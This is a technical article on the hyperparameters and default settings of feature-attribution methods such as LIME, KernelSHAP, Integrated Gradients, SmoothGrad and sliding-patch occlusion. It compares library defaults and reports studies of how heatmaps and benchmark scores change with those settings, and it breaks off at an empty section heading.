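# Default settings of explanation methods, and whether to report results at defaults

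## What is a default configuration of an explanation method?

Explanation methods are algorithms that take a trained machine-learning model and one of its inputs, and describe what the model's output depends on. For an image classifier, the description is usually a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against the predicted label. For a model that scores loan applications, it might be a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as income or age. Nearly all explanation methods need some values besides the model and the input. The default configuration is the set of values the software uses when the user supplies none.

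The settings of an explanation method can determine what the user sees. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball 84 pixels across on an empty image of 224 by 224 pixels. They then explained the classifier's answer by sliding a square patch over the picture and recording how far the score fell at each position. With a patch 29 pixels wide, the heatmap was blank, as if no part of the picture mattered. A patch that small hides too little of the ball to change the score, but the user cannot tell that from the blank map. With the same model, picture and method, the ball showed up only when they used larger patches, 41 and 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 19 pixels across, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball.

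### Explanations as functions of their settings

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Bansal and colleagues write an attribution method as a function of the model $f$, the input $x$ and a set of settings $H$:

$$a = A(f, x, H)$$

Papers usually call the members of $H$ hyperparameters, the general machine-learning term for values set before an algorithm runs. The phrase "the explanation of this prediction" is incomplete, because $a$ depends on $H$ as well as on the model and the input.

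When the user leaves $H$ alone, its value comes from either the method's inventor or the maintainer of a software package, and the two may disagree. Inventors often recommend a range, or report the value they happened to use, and whoever writes the code must turn this into one number. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) gives short working implementations of several methods, each with specific values filled in: 32 steps for one method, a patch of 8 pixels for another, and 1,000 samples for a third. That third method's inventors had quoted its running time at 5,000 samples. The sliding patch had no recommended size to copy. Bansal and colleagues remark that nobody knows how to choose it, and they took 29 pixels as their own reference point. Some packages instead use an adaptive default, which they compute by a rule from the data, the model or the task.

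### Five common methods

Occlusion by a sliding patch is the method of the tennis-ball example and the simplest of the five. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. The attribution at position $i$ is

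$$a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the image with the patch centred on $i$. The user has to choose the width of the patch, its colour and the stride, which is the distance it moves between readings. The cost adds up quickly: on a 224-pixel image, a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 has 66 positions in each direction, so one heatmap takes 4,356 runs of the model.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many regions at once and lets a regression sort out which of them mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a complicated model with a simple linear one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an image, the software first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It makes $N$ copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of superpixels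 in each, and runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ lists which superpixels are switched on or off, $z$ is the resulting altered image, and $D$ is a measure of distance. The fitted weights are the attributions. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of non-zero fitted weights at $K$, so that a person can read the result. The segmentation algorithm is also a choice. Alber's code uses quickshift, while Bansal and colleagues use SLIC.

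KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression to compute a quantity from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players. The definition in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) goes through orderings: line up the features, add them one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins those ahead of it, and average over all possible line-ups. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the same average over subsets $S$ of the $M$ features:

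$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The term $f_x(S)$ stands for the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a sample of data rows, the background data, and averages the outputs. (This treats the features as independent of one another, which they seldom are.) Since $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets, KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of them and recovers the Shapley values by a linear regression that gives each subset the weight

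$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With four features, a subset of one or three gets weight 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. The empty and the full subset get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. The user doesn't choose a kernel width, because Lundberg and Lee derive the weights from three properties they want every attribution to have. They object that LIME's kernel, loss and penalty were chosen heuristically. The user still has to supply the background data and the number of subsets to sample.

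Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The gradient of the output at the input is an obvious measure of influence, but it can vanish where a feature plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy is to collect gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", to the actual input:

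$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives $x$ the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, so the settings are $m$ and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models and an all-zero embedding vector for text models.

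SmoothGrad deals with a different defect of gradients, which is that heatmaps made from them look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images no human could tell apart, and proposed to average it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

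The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and reports little change in the heatmaps above 50 noisy copies of the image. Both figures come from inspecting heatmaps by eye, and the paper notes that the ideal noise level depends on the image.

### Approximation settings and defining settings

The settings of these methods do two quite different jobs.

| Method | Controls approximation error | Helps define the result |
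|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | stride | patch size, patch colour |
| LIME | number of samples | kernel width, distance measure, segmentation, fill colour, $K$ |
| KernelSHAP | number of subsets | background data |
| Integrated Gradients | number of steps | baseline |
| SmoothGrad | number of noisy copies | noise level |

Settings in the middle column have a right direction. More steps or samples bring the output closer to a definite limit, and the only argument for stopping is the cost of computation. Integrated Gradients even comes with a built-in check. The attributions ought to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can compare the two numbers and raise $m$ if they disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. A poor default of this kind is a nuisance with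 a known cure. (Closer to the limit does not mean closer to the truth about the model, of course. A SmoothGrad map from a million copies is a very exact average of gradients, and whether that average is a good explanation is a separate matter.)

Settings in the right-hand column have no such direction, because changing one changes the quantity that the method computes. For example, the kernel width of LIME is 0.25 in Alber's code, and a copy with half of its superpixels greyed out counts about half as much as the untouched image. At a width of 1 the same copy would count 96 per cent as much, and at 0.1 only a little over 1 per cent. The regression at width 1 describes the model's behaviour under drastic alterations of the picture and the regression at 0.1 describes its behaviour under slight ones, so neither is a more accurate version of the other.

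The baseline works in the same way. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in Integrated Gradients is zero for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it. With a white baseline, the same pixel can get a large attribution. Alber ran the method on one photograph with baselines from black through grey to white, none of which contains any information about the picture, and got markedly different heatmaps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter and ties it to what it means for a feature to be missing, which the method's mathematics does not define.

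The same question arises for tabular data when choosing SHAP's background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its distance from the background average. If the weight for age is 2 and an applicant is 50, age contributes +20 against a background with an average age of 40 and −20 against one with an average age of 60, and both values are correct. This setting belongs partly on each side of the split, because a larger sample from the same population only reduces error, while a sample from another population changes the result.

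The random seed belongs in neither column. It determines which superpixels LIME greys out, or which noise SmoothGrad adds, and no seed is better than another or reflects what the user wants to know. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this sampling noise because of its weighting, but Bansal and colleagues got visibly different LIME heatmaps for the same prediction when they changed only the seed. The effect should fade with enough samples, so for LIME a strong dependence on the seed is mostly a sign of too few samples.

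### How researchers score explanations

To judge whether one configuration is better than another, someone has to score the explanations. Most scores are meant to measure either faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, or stability, which is how similar explanations stay when the method runs again or the input changes slightly. These terms are not used consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in the literature and found that different papers call the same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity".

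Deletion is a common test of faithfulness. The tester removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, usually by setting them to zero, and records the model's score along the way. If the explanation ranked the important pixels highest, the score should drop early. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise early. Both tests take little compute and need no human labels. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to tests of this type because an image with missing pixels looks unlike the training data. The score may fall because the image is unusual, rather than because the missing pixels carried the evidence. The tester also has to choose what replaces a removed pixel, so the metric has its own baseline.

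Localisation compares the heatmap with the region where a human annotator has outlined the object. This makes sense if the model uses the object itself to recognise it, but whether it does may be what the user of an explanation method is trying to find out. Alber found that "basketball" was the class in the ImageNet photo collection whose heatmaps fell least inside the outlined boxes. The network seemed to have learned to recognise the sports scene and not the ball, and it labelled a basketball without any such scenery as a ping-pong ball. If that reading is right, localisation would have given those heatmaps low scores even though they were accurate.

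To test stability, the tester generates two or more explanations and measures how similar they are, for instance by correlating their feature rankings. Subhash and colleagues argue that stability matters in practice because people assume that an explanation for one case carries over to a nearly identical case, and act on that assumption. But stability is at best a necessary condition, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

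The remaining approach is to build a model for which the tester knows the correct attributions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* includes small tests of this kind. One uses a decision tree over 10 features, and another uses a tree that relies on only 3 of 100 available features. The tester can compute exact Shapley values for such models and measure the error of each estimate. Regression was much more accurate in these tests than averaging over a sample of orderings. In the second tree, the correct attribution for each of the 97 unused features is zero.

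Even complete knowledge of the model does not always settle which attribution is better, though. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all of the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller value limits the output. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum alone. They call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what further fact about the function could decide it.

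Real models add a second difficulty. A developer can tune a classifier by choosing the settings that make the fewest errors on held-out labelled examples, but for a large network there are no labels for how much each pixel contributed. A strange-looking heatmap may be a failure of the method or an accurate picture of a network that behaves strangely. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule out that the speckle they were smoothing away reflected how the network classifies. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they argued from axioms instead. Alber concludes that explanation methods lack a clear metric for selecting their settings, and he suspects that experts who choose by eye will favour heatmaps that confirm what they already believe.

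Anyone who compares explanation methods must run each one at some configuration, and researchers disagree about which configuration should count. In 2022, the benchmark Compare-xAI explicitly used the defaults. A score at defaults shows what a user who tunes nothing will get, while a score after tuning shows what the method can do, provided it was tuned on a measure the user cares about.

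## Which settings do explanation methods choose for themselves?

Some defaults are constants in the source code, such as a sample count of 1,000, so every test at defaults uses the same number. An adaptive default is a rule that stays the same across tests but can give a different number for each dataset, model or task.

### Documented defaults

Both the LIME package, which Ribeiro and colleagues released with their method, and the SHAP package, which contains KernelSHAP, mix the two kinds. Other developers have wrapped or rewritten both methods, often with different values. The table below includes two other versions of LIME, from DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* and from Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models. It also includes five other versions of KernelSHAP, from RAPIDS (for graphics processors), Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page, MindSpore, PnPXAI's *KernelShap* page and *kernelshap*,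 an R package. The last row is from shapiq, which explains models made of decision trees, as part of SHAP does. In the table, $d$ is the number of features.

| Package and method | Setting | Default | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, tables | kernel width | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | computed |
| LIME, tables | samples; distance | 5,000; Euclidean | fixed |
| LIME, images | kernel width | 0.25 | fixed |
| LIME, images | samples; distance | 1,000; cosine | fixed |
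| DIANNA, LIME for tables | kernel width | 25 | fixed |
| Xplique, LIME | kernel width; samples; distance | 45; 150; Euclidean | fixed |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | subsets | $2d + 2048$ | computed |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP since 0.47.0 | features kept | 10 | fixed |
| RAPIDS and Seldon, KernelSHAP | subsets | $2d + 2048$ | computed |
| MindSpore, KernelSHAP | subsets | 5,000 | fixed |
| PnPXAI, KernelSHAP | subsets; baseline | 25; zeros | fixed |
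| *kernelshap*, KernelSHAP | subsets | all up to $d = 8$, then part exact and part sampled | computed |
| SHAP, trees since 0.47 | how to remove features | depends on whether the user supplies background data | computed |
| shapiq, trees | how to remove features | path-dependent | fixed |

Default settings for the same method differ widely between libraries. DIANNA calls the LIME package's code, but for a table with four columns it uses a kernel width of 25, where the LIME package would use 1.5. The LIME package's rule would give 25 only for a table with about 1,100 columns. For an input with 20 features, KernelSHAP evaluates 2,088 subsets in SHAP, 5,000 in MindSpore and 25 in PnPXAI. If an image has more than 25 segments, 25 subsets give the regression fewer observations than unknowns. Xplique's width of 45 and LIME's 0.25 for images are harder to compare because they are used with different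 distance measures. In Captum, a library for PyTorch models, a user can replace the width, distance and shape of the kernel together by writing a function that returns a weight for each altered copy of the input.

The packages also differ in which settings have a default. SHAP's KernelSHAP has no default for the background data, whereas the R package uses 200 rows and PnPXAI uses zeros. When a user supplies background data, SHAP may use only a subsample of it. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0 (May 2026) added a log message for when this happens. Some constants are not available as settings. For example, a notebook in SHAP's documentation gives the empty and full subsets a weight of 10,000 in place of the infinite weight in the theory.

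### Defaults computed from the data

LIME's kernel width for tables is the plainest adaptive rule. The LIME code takes the square root of the kernel that Ribeiro and colleagues published, so the weight of a sample at distance $D$, as Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, write it, is

$$w(D) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\kappa^2}\right), \qquad \kappa = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

Take a sample at distance $\sqrt{d}$, which is typical if every feature differs from the explained row by about one standard deviation. With four features, the distance is 2, the width is 1.5 and the weight is $\exp(-4/4.5)$, or 0.41. With 100 features, the distance is 10, the width is 7.5 and the weight is $\exp(-100/112.5)$, which is 0.41 again. (Without the square root, both would be 0.17.)

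The width needs to grow with the number of columns because distances do. If it stayed at 1.5, the sample in the larger table would weigh about two ten-billionths, leaving the regression with almost nothing to fit. The factor of 0.75 is less well justified. Stadler and colleagues say only that they believe it proved most useful in the developers' experiments.

Even with a constant weight at $\sqrt{d}$, explanations are not equally local. By default, the package also cuts every continuous feature into quartiles and records only whether a sampled value lies in the same quartile as the explained row. The distance is then the square root of the number of features that differ. With four columns, samples that differ in one, two, three or all four features have weights of 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. With 100 columns, a random sample differs in about 75 features, so nearly all samples have weights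 between 0.47 and 0.56. Weights this similar have little effect, so the result is close to an unweighted regression on samples from the whole range of the training data, and is less local than a user would expect from the method's name.

It also follows that no sample can weigh less than 0.41 at these defaults. Stadler and colleagues, who do not bin features into quartiles, criticise LIME for wasting model runs on samples so distant that their weight is barely above zero. That criticism applies to narrow kernels but not to the package's default settings.

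The more serious limitation is that the rule ignores the model. Stadler and colleagues point out that the width should be small where the model is highly non-linear, and that a model can be nearly linear in one region and strongly curved in another. Suppose that two models have the same four standardised features, but one computes $\sin(x_1)$ and the other $\sin(5x_1)$. At a row of zeros, their slopes are 1 and 5. LIME's width is 1.5 for both. If the user turns the quartiles off and has LIME draw its samples around the row (both are options in the package), then with many samples the fitted weight of $x_1$ for a model $\sin(\omega x_1)$ approaches

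$$\omega\, e^{-\omega^2 s^2/2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the samples after weighting, here 0.69. The fitted weight is 0.71 for the first model, a tolerable answer. For the second it is 0.001, so the explanation presents $x_1$ as irrelevant when it is the only feature the model uses. A width of 0.1 would give 4.4 for the second model, but hardly any of the default 5,000 samples would then have a noticeable weight, so the user would have to raise the sample count as well.

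SHAP's documentation gives KernelSHAP's default sample count as $2d + 2048$, where $d$ is the number of features. The empty and full subsets need no sampling, which leaves $2^d - 2$ subsets to evaluate.

| Features | Subsets to evaluate | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | all |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,190 | 2,074 | 25% |
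| 14 | 16,382 | 2,076 | 13% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |

With up to 11 features, KernelSHAP's default budget covers every subset, and the regression can recover the Shapley values exactly for the given background data. With 12 or more, the software has to sample subsets, so the same default gives approximate values. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets but increases the budget by only two.

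Other packages switch from exact values to sampling at different numbers of features. MindSpore's fixed 5,000 subsets are enough for exact values with 12 features. The R package computes exact values only for up to eight features, so for a table with nine columns it samples some of the subsets, while SHAP uses all 510 and gives exact values. Seldon keeps SHAP's formula for the number of subsets but encourages users to experiment with that number.

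After evaluating the subsets, SHAP can drop some features from the regression. Until version 0.47.0, the default for this step was also adaptive. If the software had covered at least 20 per cent of the subsets, it kept every feature; otherwise it selected features by the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of features. By the table above, the switch came between 13 and 14 features. Since 0.47.0, the default has been to keep at most ten features. On a table with 11 columns, the software now evaluates every subset but still sets at least one attribution to zero, so the default is exact only up to ten features.

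### Defaults computed from the model

SHAP can also choose the algorithm for computing attributions, through a general interface that takes a model and some background data. In a copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py* that predates version 0.47.0, the code first checks whether the model is linear, then whether it consists of decision trees, then whether it is a sum of separate functions of single features. Each of these model types has its own fast algorithm. For any other model with an ordinary table as background data, the code uses exact enumeration for up to 10 features and permutation, a method based on orderings of the features, for more than 10. If the user has grouped the features into a hierarchy, the limit for exact enumeration rises to 32.

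For text and images, the code normally uses a third algorithm, partition, which works through a hierarchy of feature groups. It produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that respects the grouping. The type of data therefore affects what the software estimates as well as how it does so.

KernelSHAP does not appear in this sequence, so in that version a user who relied on the general interface at its defaults would never have run it. "SHAP at defaults" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the function, because KernelSHAP and SHAP's general interface, each at its defaults, are different methods for most models.

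For tree models, another setting is the convention for filling in missing features, which affects what the attributions mean. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three conventions. The software can insert fixed baseline values, average over values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features (the marginal distribution), or average only over values that fit with the remaining features (the conditional distribution). Lin and colleagues note that the first two are common in practice because they are simple to estimate, while some researchers regard the third as more informative.

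SHAP's tree explainer offers two ways to handle missing features. The interventional option takes replacement values from background data, which amounts to the marginal convention. The path-dependent option needs no background data. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. Since version 0.47, the default is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent if not.

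A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a bank has 100 past applicants: 40 with both a high income and savings, 40 with neither, 10 with only a high income and 10 with only savings. A decision tree splits on income first, then on savings, and gives a score of 10 to applicants who have both and 0 to everyone else. The average score is 4, so the two attributions for an applicant with both must add up to 6.

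| What the algorithm knows | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 4 | 4 |
| high income | 5 | 8 |
| savings | 5 | 5 |
| both | 10 | 10 |
| Attribution of income | 3 | 4.5 |
| Attribution of savings | 3 | 1.5 |

Income and savings play symmetrical roles in both the tree and the data, and neither has any effect without the other. The interventional option splits the credit equally between them. The path-dependent option gives income three times as much credit as savings, only because income is at the top of the tree. Of those with a high income, 80 per cent also have savings, and the algorithm uses this figure when only income is known. When only savings are known, the algorithm reaches the income split first and weights its two branches equally. A fully conditional average would be 8 whichever of the two was known, and would again split the credit equally, with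 3 for each. So the path-dependent option does not simply estimate the conditional convention, at least in this tree.

A user who passes a background dataset to SHAP's tree explainer, perhaps because a tutorial did, gets different attributions from one who does not, though both use SHAP's defaults. In shapiq, the default is path-dependent, and the user has to request the interventional option by name.

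### Defaults that depend on the task

LIME's package has separate explainers for tables and images, with the different widths, distances and sample counts given above. In the general SHAP code, the way words are hidden also depends on what the model produces, even if the sentence is the same. For language models that generate text, the code replaces hidden words with an ellipsis and merges adjacent ellipses into one. It uses a different filler for other text models.

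The units of the attributions can change as well. By default, the tree explainer explains the model's "raw" output. For a two-class model from the library XGBoost, this is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. For a random forest from scikit-learn, it is the probability. An attribution of 1 would raise a prediction from 50 to 73 per cent in the XGBoost model, but from 0 to 100 per cent in the random forest. This difference doesn't affect rankings of features within one explanation, but it does affect a score that uses the size of the attributions.

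LIME chooses its feature selection algorithm based on how many features the user wants in the explanation, which is 10 by default for tables. If the number is 6 or less, the software adds features to the regression one at a time. Above 6, it fits all features once, multiplies each feature's weight by its value in the row, and keeps the features with the highest results. Someone who asks for 5 features may therefore not get the top 5 from the list of 10.

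### Defaults that depend on the results so far

All of these rules fix the settings before the explanation starts, but a setting can also depend on intermediate results. S-LIME, a variant of LIME that Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, uses such results to determine whether to keep sampling. Stadler and colleagues list S-LIME among the responses to the most frequent complaint about LIME, that two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations, sometimes even differing on whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

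LIME's explanations differ between runs partly because of near-ties. If the software selects features one at a time and two candidates fit almost equally well, the winner depends on which samples it drew. S-LIME tests whether the leader's advantage is larger than sampling noise would explain, and if it isn't, draws more samples and tests again. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so if the advantage is one standard error at 1,000 samples and the test requires two, S-LIME will need about 4,000. A clear winner may need no extra samples. If two features are exactly tied, no number of samples would be enough, so this kind of rule also needs a limit on the number of samples. That limit and the strictness of the test are themselves settings.

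The R package for KernelSHAP has a similar default. According to *Package ‘kernelshap’* (2025), when there are too many features for exact values, the algorithm continues until the standard errors of the SHAP values are small enough. This keeps precision roughly constant while the amount of computation varies, whereas SHAP's $2d + 2048$ keeps computation nearly constant while precision varies. Constant precision seems the better default for settings that only control approximation error, at least when the model takes little compute to run. It would not help users choose a kernel width or a removal convention, because more samples can't settle those choices.

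### What "at defaults" refers to

Suppose a benchmark runs LIME and KernelSHAP at their packages' defaults on a table with 8 columns and on another with 30. LIME's kernel width is 2.1 on the first table and 4.1 on the second. KernelSHAP covers all 254 subsets on the first, but only about 2,100 out of a billion on the second, where it also sets at least 20 attributions to zero. If KernelSHAP's score falls, the cause may be the larger number of features, the thinner sampling or the limit of ten nonzero attributions, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The benchmark could hold these settings constant, but then it wouldn't test what a user of the package gets. It seems best to treat an adaptive rule as part of the method under test and to record the values it produced.

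The version belongs in that record too. SHAP version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025, introduced both the default of ten features and the current rule for trees. The release notes list only one breaking change, to a bar plot. They list the change for trees as a refactoring and omit the limit of ten features, although it is in the function's documentation. Anyone who ran KernelSHAP at SHAP's defaults in 2022, the year of Compare-xAI, used the older rule, and the same call can now return different attributions on a table with 11 or more columns.

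## How much do explanations change when a setting is changed?

Packages with different defaults may still produce nearly the same explanation, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether using 25 subsets or 2,088 will change a user's results. To find out, researchers change one setting and hold everything else constant. Some then compare the explanations themselves, and others compare the scores the explanations receive. These two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same change.

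### Heatmaps of the same prediction

After their tennis-ball test, Bansal and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of the question. They used seven methods: LIME, the sliding patch, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region of a picture that, when blurred, sharply lowers the classifier's confidence. It refines a rough mask of that region step by step. Its settings include the number of steps, the blur radius and, if the user starts from a random mask, the seed.

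The test pictures were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classifiers labelled correctly. Two classifiers were the standard networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions of the same networks, trained to give the same label after small adversarial changes to the pixels. This training made them less accurate. The robust versions classified 51 and 56 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, against 69 and 76 per cent for the standard ones.

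For each picture, the researchers made a reference heatmap, usually using the default settings chosen by the method's inventors. Then they changed one setting and measured how similar the new heatmap was to the reference. The table gives the average structural similarity index, where 1 means the heatmaps are identical.

| Setting changed | Reference and alternatives | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet |
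|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50; 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch, small change of width | 53; 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch, large change of width | 29; 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, seed | 0; 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0; 1 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

On the standard classifiers, changing LIME's random seed altered its heatmaps more than a large change in patch width altered those of the sliding-patch method. This suggests that LIME was using too few samples. Raising the number of samples from 500 to 1,000 also changed LIME's heatmaps, as one would expect if neither number is enough for an image with 50 superpixels.

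How bad the LIME result looks depends on the measure of similarity. By a measure based on the edges in the heatmaps, LIME's results for different seeds were very similar. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines give every heatmap much the same structure. The similarity is therefore little evidence that LIME identifies the same superpixels as important when the seed changes.

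More computation would not make the heatmaps for different patch widths more alike, because the width is a defining setting. Nearly blank heatmaps like those in the tennis-ball test also occurred with real photographs. When a white fence filled most of the frame, even a 53-pixel patch gave attributions of almost zero.

The number of steps in Meaningful Perturbation is harder to classify because its effect depended on the model. For the robust ResNet, it behaved like a setting that only controls approximation error: on a photograph of a studio couch, the heatmap settled within about 10 steps. For the standard ResNet on the same photograph, the heatmap looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. At the default of 300 steps, the standard ResNet's heatmap therefore depends partly on when the search happens to stop, and running the search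 for longer does not fix this.

Increasing the blur radius from 5 to 30 made heatmaps noisier and more scattered for the standard ResNet, but smoother and more compact for the robust ResNet. A default radius tuned on one network would therefore have been a poor choice for the other.

SmoothGrad's heatmaps approach a limit as the number of noisy copies grows, but more slowly than they seem to by eye. Smilkov and colleagues had seen little change above 50 copies. Bansal and colleagues agree that the heatmaps look stable, but for GoogLeNet the similarity between heatmaps made with 50 copies and those made with more was only 0.64. They also found that as they added copies, the SmoothGrad heatmaps of the standard ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient heatmaps of the robust ResNet. They consider this misleading because the two networks behave differently. However, both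 networks may rely on similar parts of the picture, with noise having hidden the similarity, and the experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations.

### Scores of single explanations

Two heatmaps can differ in many pixels and still be equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored every heatmap for localisation, deletion and insertion. For each picture, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the values of one setting, then averaged these standard deviations over all pictures.

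Localisation was by far the most sensitive of these scores. Changing the patch width by one pixel hardly altered the heatmaps of the standard networks, but the localisation error had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12 on means of 0.35 and 0.46. That is about a quarter of the mean, although the paper at one point describes it as 10 per cent of the mean. Localisation is probably this sensitive because it uses a cut-off to turn a heatmap into a region, and a pixel just above the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change. The same one-pixel change moved the insertion scores by only about 0.02, on means of 0.5 and 0.6.

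On average, scores were 2.4 times less variable for robust classifiers than for standard ones. SmoothGrad's insertion scores varied less than a quarter as much on robust networks as on standard ones, while LIME showed practically no difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes in many pixels but not to the removal of whole superpixels. Sensitivity to a setting therefore depends partly on the model, and a benchmark that tested SmoothGrad only on robust networks would make its default of 50 copies look better than it is for most users.

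### Why averages can stay still

Benchmarks usually report one score per method, averaged over a dataset. Such an average can stay the same while individual explanations change a great deal. Suppose a tester scores LIME on three pictures, first with three seeds and then with three numbers of superpixels:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 25 superpixels | 50 superpixels | 100 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
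| Picture A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Picture B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Picture C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Changing either the seed or the number of superpixels moves each picture's score within the same range, 0.4 to 0.6. The seed has no effect on the average, because a gain on one picture cancels a loss on another, but changing the number of superpixels shifts the average as much as the individual scores, since all three move in the same direction.

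When Bansal and colleagues compared dataset averages, the standard deviation of LIME's insertion score was 130.5 times as large for changes in the number of superpixels as for changes in the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect of the seed, and the number of steps had 74 times the effect. Seeds still matter for individual pictures, where changing LIME's seed moved the insertion score by a standard deviation of 0.042 to 0.046, depending on the classifier.

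Most of the factor of 130.5 may come from the averaging. If the seed's effects on different pictures are unrelated, averaging over 1,735 pictures divides their standard deviation by the square root of 1,735, which is about 42. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a setting that shifts every picture equally. On these assumptions, the ratio for a single picture would be only about 3. The number of superpixels would still be the more important setting, and its effect would remain however many samples LIME drew. But the seed would matter to a doctor explaining one scan, even if it doesn't affect how a benchmark ranks methods.

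### How many samples are enough?

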